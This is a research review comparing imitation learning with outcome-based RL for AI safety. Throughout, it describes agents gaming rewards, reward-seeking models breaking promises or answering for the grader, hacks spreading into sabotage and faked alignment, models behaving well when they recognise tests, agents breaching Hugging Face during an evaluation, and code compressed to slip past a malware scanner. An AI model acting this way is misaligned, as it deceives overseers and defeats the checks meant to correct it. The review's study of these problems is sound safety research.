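To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The base model was Mixtral, an open language model, which also wrote the student's lines. The agent received more reward when a separate program scored the student's reply as more positive. The researchers capped the total KL divergence for each 256-token conversation at either 10 or 20 nats. They had found a fixed penalty per token hard to tune, because the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent discovered a good enough strategy.

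The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored half a point, so a long exchange of silences earned a high total. When its divergence from the base model was capped at 20 nats, the agent used much of this allowance at the start to establish the pattern, and continuing it then added little divergence. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more silences. With a 10-nat cap, it did the same less reliably. A cap of 10 nats corresponds to something the base model would do about once in 22,000 times, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept ignoring the student. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, rated the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

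When the total divergence allowed was held constant, silences were no less frequent in longer conversations, although the average divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence. Their experiment shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that few people would show. It doesn't confirm the theory's more alarming claim, that maximising reward is simple enough that an imitator can't rule it out.

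Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the set includes the true explanation, and under that explanation people would never take some action, the imitator gives the action zero probability. An agent kept within any finite KL divergence of the imitator then can't take it either. They prove that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and they expect that staying close to one would limit how far an agent could exceed human intelligence.

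### Where imitation runs out

An imitator learns from the situations its demonstrators were in. A small mistake may put it in a situation they rarely faced, where it has less to copy and is more likely to make another. An imitator that makes mistakes on 1% of its actions has a 37% chance of completing 100 actions without one, and less than a 1% chance of completing 500. Human text helps because it includes many examples of people noticing and fixing their errors, but it has far fewer complete records of someone working on one task for days.

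The other limit is that imitation needs someone to imitate. Steven Byrnes illustrates this with a world where no human has ever played Go. An imitator there would have nothing to learn from, but AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, could still become a superb player.

Copying the results of learning may also be much easier than copying learning itself. Byrnes imagines stopping AlphaZero's chess training at grandmaster level, around 2,500 Elo, and training a second network on a record of AlphaZero's improvement up to that point. He is confident that the second network could not continue the improvement to 3,500 just by predicting what comes next. One critic replied that a language model could write out positions and their estimated values, search through them as text, and update itself on the results. That might well work, but the model would then be learning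 from which moves win as well as from a record of AlphaZero's progress.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that a language model can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he argues that it can't imitate how Joe changes over that month well enough to learn another subject that is missing from its training data. If millions of language models were sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years and updated themselves on whatever seemed right, he expects their errors would compound until the whole system went badly wrong. He therefore thinks such a system needs an objective to test its ideas against, which he expects to make it ruthless by default.

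A commenter objected that humans in the box would make the progress and keep their social instincts, so a good enough imitation of humans should too. On this view, Byrnes has described a weakness in current imitators rather than in imitation itself. The commenter also wondered whether people who could remember only the last hour might still invent things by taking obsessive notes, as a language model can. Nobody has settled this, partly because developers have focused on RL instead.

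Byrnes largely agrees with Cohen and Hutter about safety. He doesn't expect imitators to be ruthless by default, since the people they copy are not. He disagrees with those who think this makes superintelligence safe, because he expects developers to switch to other methods once imitation stops producing gains. Imitation could still make a model much more capable than any one person, since the model can combine the knowledge of many people and work much faster. How much RL adds to such a model is a separate question from whether a pure imitator would be safe.

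### When the demonstrator is another AI

All these arguments assume that the model imitates people. In distillation, a student model imitates another model instead. A student trained only by imitation, without any reward, can still copy an RL-trained teacher's planning, its strategies and perhaps its exploits. If the teacher is the best policy in the formula above, a perfect student has exactly the same probabilities. Cohen and Hutter's opening observation about humans then has little bearing on the student, which isn't imitating a human.

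The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that would be hard to classify. Its developer trained one teacher with large-scale RL and another, for safety, with fine-tuning on examples and a separate round of RL. It then used on-policy distillation to combine what the two had learned in a student model, which writes its own text and learns to match the teachers' predictions for that text. This reduces compounding errors because the student gets guidance in the situations its own mistakes lead to. But the guidance comes from models trained with RL, so counting only the RL compute spent on the student would miss most of RL's influence.

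Ordinary pretraining is becoming a milder case of the same thing, because more of the training text now comes from other models. Developers who want to keep the safety benefits of imitation therefore need to know who or what wrote that text, as well as how much of the training is imitation.

### Choosing what the model imitates

Developers can also make a model safer by editing its training text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmful content and had a language model rewrite harmful passages with explanations of the danger. They also added dialogues in which an assistant refuses bad requests, and tagged harmful text so that the model could avoid it when writing. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of attempts that produced harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The method is useful against misuse, but this result doesn't test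 whether a model would pursue aims of its own.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering that question in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI, then asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

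The documents closely matched many of the test scenarios, but the effect also appeared on questions with no matching documents, where bad choices fell from 40% to 6%. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. Scores on a set of ability tests fell by two to four percentage points. Other language models wrote the documents, including some trained to reason with RL, so even this attempt to shape imitation involved some distillation.

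These models were small, and they were tested on choosing answers rather than on how they acted. Tice and colleagues also didn't apply outcome-based RL afterwards, so later studies had to test whether the effect lasts through it. Most of those studies added the documents during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

| Study | Extra documents | Training afterwards | What remained |
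|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Scenarios where AIs behave well | Imitation of examples and tuning on preferred replies | 9% bad choices, against 34% without the documents |
| OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) | The same kind of scenarios | Imitation of examples, then RL on maths, code and reasoning | A small effect on similar questions and no consistent benefit over bad-AI documents elsewhere |
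| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about admirable AIs | Imitation of examples, then RL on tasks that teach harmlessness | The improvement lasted through RL |
| Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* | Rules for a fictional shipping dispatcher | RL on tasks where following the rules and saving money gave the same answer | Only a weak preference for the rules over a control model |

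OpenAI and Anthropic tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI used a model about the size of its o4-mini and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. On most of its realistic tests, it found no clear difference between models trained on documents about good AIs and models trained on documents about bad ones. Anthropic's documents explained the principles it wanted Claude to follow, and its RL supported the same aim by rewarding harmless behaviour. A large set of documents and stories had already reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% before RL. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages it.

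They also found that imitation works better when the examples include reasons. In tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, training Claude on examples where it avoided the bad action reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on documents about its intended values can change what it learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if the earlier documents described different values.

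Baines and colleagues tested how robust such values are. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for dispatchers on assigning trading runs fairly, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair and cheapest choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. In a separate test, the later examples left out two of the charter's rules. The model followed those rules only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the charter.

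The setting was artificial, most results came from one training run, and frontier developers may have better methods. But the result is a reason not to rely on the proportion of compute spent on imitation, because a little later training can determine which of the behaviours learned from text a model follows. The change was also easy to miss in conversation, where the model that had turned to saving money endorsed the charter about as often as the one that still followed it.

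## What changes in a model as outcome-based training is scaled up?

Much of the later training that can override the values a model learned by imitation is now outcome-based RL, so the case for the proposals depends on how this training changes a model. The most direct evidence is about reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else.

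In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) picked this transcript as an illustration in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

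Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. A coding model that has learned to mark every difficult test "skip" is reward hacking, even if it has no concept of a grader. A reward-seeker keeps track of what the grader rewards and tries to do it. It is hard to detect because it acts just like a well-intentioned model wherever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

### How to measure reward-seeking

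Højmark and colleagues work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They avoided the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models often recognise such a statement as a test. One model said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

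The method has four steps:

1. Choose a point of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a compact one-line expression, called a comprehension, or with a for-loop.
2. Have a language model write thousands of memos, articles and other documents set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. Train one copy of the model to predict these documents, as in pretraining. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
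4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what the grader and the users like and leave out how AI models behave, since a model might simply imitate any behaviour it read about. The measure is then

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops − rate when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions

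If the first rate is 90% and the second is 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignores both would have a gap near zero. For their main results, the researchers convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so that changes can still show up in a style the model already uses almost always or almost never. The gap in this example becomes about 3.0.

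The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and the models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model disposed to please users might reasonably assume that they like whatever the grader rewards.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

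In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. For the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Their blog post on the study adds that the difference between the two trained models matches Redwood's view of how thoroughly each had learned to hack. Learning to hack therefore seems to make a model more inclined to follow the grader's preferences in general, even on choices as trivial as list style.

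### The o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in training, from an o3 RL run that trained only for capability, with no safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They then tested the altered copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

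On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to every authority it read about. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that tests promise-keeping, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets that the researchers examined closely. They also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the rise.

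The most striking result also came from the promise-keeping task, in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool that it needs to finish its coding assignment. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped what the grader and the leadership want.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
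|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before anyone altered its beliefs, so the 87% figure does not show that it learned to lie from the documents. The documents had a much larger effect when they led the model to believe that honesty would be rewarded, and it then broke its promise far less often. In that version, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so the model was following the grader over its developers even when it behaved honestly.

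In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The difference between the two beliefs was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

These results come from a single training run, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives released models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its RL on checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained with outcome-based RL becomes a reward-seeker.

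The amount and variety of RL might explain the difference. A trick for passing one kind of test earns reward only on that kind of test, while working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on almost any task. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model. It predicts that the less likely an AI is to think about reward at the start, the more varied its RL has to be before such thinking becomes dominant, but that with enough variety it still does. Nobody has yet checked this prediction against real training runs that differ only in variety.

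### Do hacks spread, and do they last?

A hack does less damage if it stays in the task where the model learned it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) tested whether hacks stay contained, using four environments that each had a loophole nobody told the models about.

| Loophole | What models learned to do |
|---|---|
| Rules that apply only in some contexts | Behave safely only when the situation looked like a test |
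| An automatic measure of quality | Copy text that raised the score |
| A score field the model could edit | Change its own score |
| A reward that depends on the model's own assessment | Claim too often that its answers were right |

The models often found these loopholes, and sometimes their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. In those cases, a developer watching only the usual scores would have seen a successful training run. The habits carried over to other tasks, but only in limited ways.

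The study also found that models can learn a hack by imitation, when they are fine-tuned on the outputs of a capable model that has already learned it. In several cases, though, the hack was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through RL than from one that had copied it. This gives imitation a modest advantage, since copied hacks may be easier to correct, but a developer still has to notice them first.

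Filtering the text a model is trained to imitate may not be enough to keep such habits out. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been fine-tuned on examples but not trained with RL. It sometimes committed blackmail in a contrived test and got confused about the date, and both traits came largely from the model that had written the examples. For certain small sets of prompts, deleting the prompts and their replies did not remove the traits, but having a different model write the replies did.

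Anthropic has reported wider effects than the ICML study found. In late 2025, its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, then used RL to train it on tasks from the company's real training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to agree with its developers' aims, which nobody had trained it to do. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced those other behaviors. Højmark and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy because it can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

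The remedy's success suggests that much of the harm came from the model learning to do what it understood to be forbidden. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes a related explanation, in which a model that practises shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and can then apply that lesson elsewhere.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2026 work on a reward-seeker as evidence that such a model may also carry out cyberattacks on its own and may act to get around the judge that scores it.

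Penalizing hacks can teach a model to hide them, so one proposed alternative keeps outcome-based RL but isolates what the model learns from hacking. When a monitor flags a hack, training stores what the model learned from it in a separate set of parameters, which the developer later deletes. In small models with simple monitors, this removed even some hacks that the monitor could not detect, while the models still learned the intended task. If the method works on frontier models, developers could remove much of the hacking while still rewarding results.

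### How outcome rewards change a model's reasoning

RL also affects how readable a model's reasoning is. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies the odd and seemingly nonsensical wording that has appeared in reasoning models' chains of thought. It proves that outcome-based RL doesn't limit how far the wording can drift, because the wording isn't part of what an answer checker evaluates. Fine-tuning on examples does limit the drift, because it corrects the wording token by token.

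Koller found that drift appeared when RL taught a model to solve kinds of reasoning problem that it couldn't already solve with the base model's abilities. So the loss of readability comes with the ability that developers use RL to obtain. He also proved that a developer can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. His work is among the clearest evidence for the imitation proposals because it compares outcome rewards with imitation directly. Strange wording matters because it makes bad aims harder for people to spot, though it isn't itself evidence of bad aims.

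### What happens when RL rewards good behaviour

If RL can spread bad habits, it may also be able to spread good ones. OpenAI tested this in June 2026 in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction under pressure. One was designed to test whether a model would admit uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. They mixed a small amount of this material into an otherwise standard RL run and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and the same amount of RL compute.

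The model trained on good traits did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking that differed from anything in its training. Training on good behaviour in health conversations alone also improved the model's results on tests unrelated to health. Prompts to play a harmful character had less effect on it than on the comparison model, but it responded just as well to prompts for better health advice.

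It also resisted later training on bad medical advice, which made a model without this RL behave much worse in other areas. That comparison is weaker because the other model had received no RL at all, so some of the resistance may have come from RL in general, regardless of what it rewarded.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open OpenAI model but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect their training material was not good enough to improve newer models, which also had less room to get better.

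At equal compute, the effect of RL depended on what it rewarded, which counts against a simple rule that more RL makes a model worse. These findings do not vindicate RL that rewards only outcomes, because the added reward judged how the model behaved in a conversation. They may offer some support for rewarding conduct, although the researchers scored whole replies rather than individual steps.

There are two reasons for caution. First, a reward-seeker would also do well on most of the 53 tests, because each has a grader and it is usually easy to guess what that grader rewards. Running the contrastive test on this model would help show whether its aims had improved or it had only become better at guessing. Second, Baum argues that an agent able to tell alignment training from ordinary task training can learn to respect safety rules only when it recognises alignment training. Such an agent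 would answer questions about the rules well but ignore them in the middle of a long task.

### Why the fall in visible misbehaviour is ambiguous

Released models have in some ways become better behaved while developers have scaled up RL. In a test where models could falsify data labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36% of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 0.17%, according to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also misbehaved significantly less than earlier Gemini models. These results need explaining if outcome-based RL steadily corrupts models.

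But both models also mentioned being tested. GPT-6 Astra did so in 41–51% of samples, and Gemini 4 Argon once greeted the evaluators in its chain of thought. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the model's low rates are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

If a well-meaning model and a reward-seeker that recognises the test would both behave well, we can't tell them apart by their good behaviour. The o3 result gives some support to this worry, since the late checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

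Still, the model's stated awareness of being tested can't explain the whole fall. If the figures for GPT-6 Astra describe the same runs, about half of its samples did not mention a test. Even if that half contained all the falsified labels, its falsification rate would be only about 0.35%, far below 36%. Test awareness could explain the rest only if the model recognised tests without saying so.

Models sometimes reason openly about the grader, but perhaps not every time it influences them. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

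The fall is also uneven. METR, an independent evaluator, recorded a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same way.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers. This fits reward-seeking well, but investigators had to infer the motive from the agents' written reasoning, and the incident alone can't show which part of their training produced it.

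*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found a milder version of this behaviour in the laboratory. In 97% of the cases where its agents cheated, their reasoning showed that they recognised that cheating conflicted with their instructions, and in 35% they considered whether anyone would catch them. Explaining the rules better would probably not have prevented much of this cheating.

### Which training pressures make a trait more common?

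To know whether any of the three features would help, researchers need to know why RL makes a trait spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form it is

change in how common a trait is = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task and thinks about the grader in 8 of them. Six of those 8 attempts pass, compared with 4 of the other 8. The covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is 0.0625, and the average reward is 0.625, so the formula gives a rise of 0.1. If training reproduced attempts in proportion to their reward, the model would think about the grader in 60% of its next attempts, up from 50%. Such thinking would become more common because it is correlated with passing, even though it is not itself rewarded.

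In small language models, traits correlated with reward became more common, and traits correlated with failure became rarer. A trait that never appeared in any output could not become more or less common. The model's starting point therefore matters a great deal, which supports shaping the model through imitation before RL begins. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which RL builds on tendencies from the model's earlier training.

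In December 2026, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several models and RL set-ups, and hope that developers can use it to find and remove the pressure behind a bad trait instead of penalising the behaviour after it appears.

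Imitation, process supervision and short horizons would each affect the development of a trait differently. Imitation affects how common the trait is before RL starts and how much RL follows to amplify it. Process supervision can stop a bad trait from being rewarded, if the grader recognises it. A short horizon prevents later rewards from reinforcing the trait's early stages. Most of the experiments changed only one of the three, and none changed the horizon.

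| Study | Difference between the models compared | Feature it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues, o3 run | Amount of RL | Compute mainly on imitation |
| *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* | Hack learned through RL or copied from a teacher | Imitation |
| Koller | RL on answers or fine-tuning on examples | Imitation |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | What the RL rewarded | Type of reward, but not steps against results |

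The evidence best supports the case for keeping RL runs small, though the o3 checkpoints differed in ability as well as in how much RL they had received. A more capable model may be better at guessing what graders will reward, regardless of how its developer trained it. Højmark and colleagues themselves expect models to discover reward-seeking more easily as they learn more about their own situation, even if the amount of RL stays the same.

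There is less evidence that rewarding individual steps stops reward-seeking. As Byrnes argued, a model trained that way may care mainly about how each step looks to its grader and might behave differently when nobody is watching.

The same goes for short horizons. MONA's experiments varied the horizon, but they measured reward hacking, not whether the agents cared about the overseer's approval. An agent with the shortest possible horizon can still care only about approval. Højmark and colleagues suggest that even a chat model trained with RLHF may be most alert to graders' wishes when it is in ordinary conversation. A short horizon could, however, limit how far an agent learns to go for approval. Breaking into another company's systems to learn how an evaluation works takes many steps, and training that judged each step as the agent took it would reinforce those steps only if an overseer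 approved of them.

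## What would keeping these features cost in capability?

A developer who kept all three features would probably get a weaker model, at least for some kinds of work. Researchers have measured parts of this loss in capability on small models and short tasks. Claims about the long tasks that frontier models now do rest mostly on argument rather than measurement.

### Short horizons and AlphaGo's surprise

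Farquhar and colleagues explain what MONA gives up using a move from the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only understood afterwards that it was brilliant. Someone rating each move as AlphaGo made it would have rated this one poorly, so short-horizon training would have discouraged it. Ordinary RL reinforces such moves because they help win the game.

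Overseers won't approve a strategy whose value they can't foresee, whether it is good or bad. In Go this only reduces capability, because the rules define winning exactly and a baffling move that wins more games is a better move. Outside games, a baffling strategy with a high score may instead be a hack. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware. The developer adds a scanner for malicious code, and under ordinary RL the agent learns to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would not teach this trick, because compressing the code would not look useful to an overseer, even one who had never thought of doing so. It would also fail to teach an honest plan whose value the overseer did not see.

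The capability lost by keeping these features depends on how well the developer can judge the final result. If a program can check the result reliably, most surprising strategies that score well really are good, so giving them up adds little safety. If the task is also long, the overseer has to forecast the value of hundreds of early actions, and each bad forecast trains the agent in the wrong direction. The loss should be smaller for work such as policy advice, where nobody can judge the result well, so an agent gains less by learning from the final score.

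Farquhar and colleagues would rather add monitoring to current systems than use MONA. They make an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. They argue that training against a weak monitor selects for failures it misses, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria.

A short horizon should still reduce capability less than pure imitation would, because MONA can outperform a human expert, while a perfect imitator can only match one. The measurements so far add little evidence on this. Ordinary RL had a loophole to exploit in MONA's coding task, and Heath's agent had barely trained and did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

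### What RL adds to a base model

Keeping RL small costs whatever a larger run would have added. To find out what that is, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

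chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. RL raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to 0% on the other. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only one.

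Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models of up to 32 billion parameters, on maths, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers read one base model's reasoning on 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, which suggests that the base models were mostly not guessing. They concluded that RL had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, whereas distillation from a stronger model did add new ones.

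Even if this is right, RL helps users a lot. Someone who asks a question once gets the model's single-attempt performance, and extra attempts only help if something can pick out the right answer. A program can do this for maths or code. Choosing answers by their results also favours hacks, but it does not train the model to produce more of them.

Later work suggests that the finding partly reflects how developers run RL. In typical training, a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's estimated success rate on that problem is 1/8, and 256 attempts at that rate would almost certainly include a success. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that more training on such a problem cannot extend what the model can solve, but makes its answers more alike. In the paper's experiment, continuing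 training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered the 256-attempt score from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During ordinary RL, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

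Ordinary RL has trouble with such problems because it learns by comparing attempts. If they all fail, they all get the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by first having the model imitate a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its own ability. They then used RL to make the new methods reliable, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, the 256-attempt score rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Combining a little imitation with RL worked better here than RL alone, although the teacher was another AI.

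For agents that use tools, RL may add more. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on the same 200 search problems, one by RL and one by imitating expert solutions. They then tested both copies and the base model on questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions, the imitation-trained copy 73 and the RL-trained copy 81.

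The RL-trained agent solved five questions that the base model could not and failed one that the base model solved, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between RL and imitation is clearer: the RL-trained agent solved nine questions that the imitator failed, while the imitator solved one that the RL-trained agent failed. But imitation did almost as well as RL on questions that needed two independent searches, so relying on it may sacrifice more capability as steps depend more on one another.

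Researchers have continued to disagree through 2026 about whether RL extends what a model can solve. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), 100 steps of RL on maths made a model more accurate on single attempts but did not let it solve problems beyond the reach of the original model in its own thinking mode. Other researchers have reported lasting gains from longer RL across several subjects. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position, that RL makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Frontier developers run RL for much longer and on more varied tasks than most of these experiments did, so the experiments probably understate what RL adds.

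### Could better sampling replace RL?

If RL mainly brings out answers that a base model can already write, a developer might find them without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling, which makes likely answers much more likely.

Suppose a base model gives a 40% probability to the only answer that follows from one opening sentence, and 20% to each of the three answers that follow from another. It starts with the second opening 60% of the time. After the change, the single answer has about 84% of the probability. The method therefore favours openings that lead to one likely line of reasoning over those that lead to several less likely ones.

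Nobody can do this calculation for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of text, rewrites it from a random point, and keeps either the old or new version, depending on the probability it assigns to each. It does this ten times per block, which takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as usual. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model.

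| Method | Competition maths | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature, a common setting that controls how random each choice of token is, recovers two-thirds of RL's apparent gain in maths by itself. Comparing an RL-trained model with a base model on ordinary settings therefore exaggerates what RL added. The programming result favours sampling, but this model's RL training had covered only maths. The extra computation may also be less of a problem than it seems, since *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a version of the sampling method that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

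Karan and Du's sampling method helps much less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a four-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems. RL raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, while a variant of the sampling method scored 9.8%. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, the original method also left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition.

Zhang and colleagues let the base model write the answers, but used the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of RL's gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL-trained model usually did, recovered 35%. So RL changed little of the text, but the method requires an RL-trained model to identify which tokens to change, and a developer who wants to avoid RL can't use it. Nobody has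 shown that sampling from a base model alone can match RL on hard problems.

### One base model, several generations

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They attribute 18 months of progress to RL and other training after pretraining. If they are right, a developer who had stopped at light tuning in 2024 would have missed most of that progress.

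This claim comes from outside analysts and does not isolate the effect of RL. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI also fed data from its training programmes back into midtraining, which is a form of imitation. The newer models also reason for longer before they answer, so some of the improvement comes from extra computation during use.

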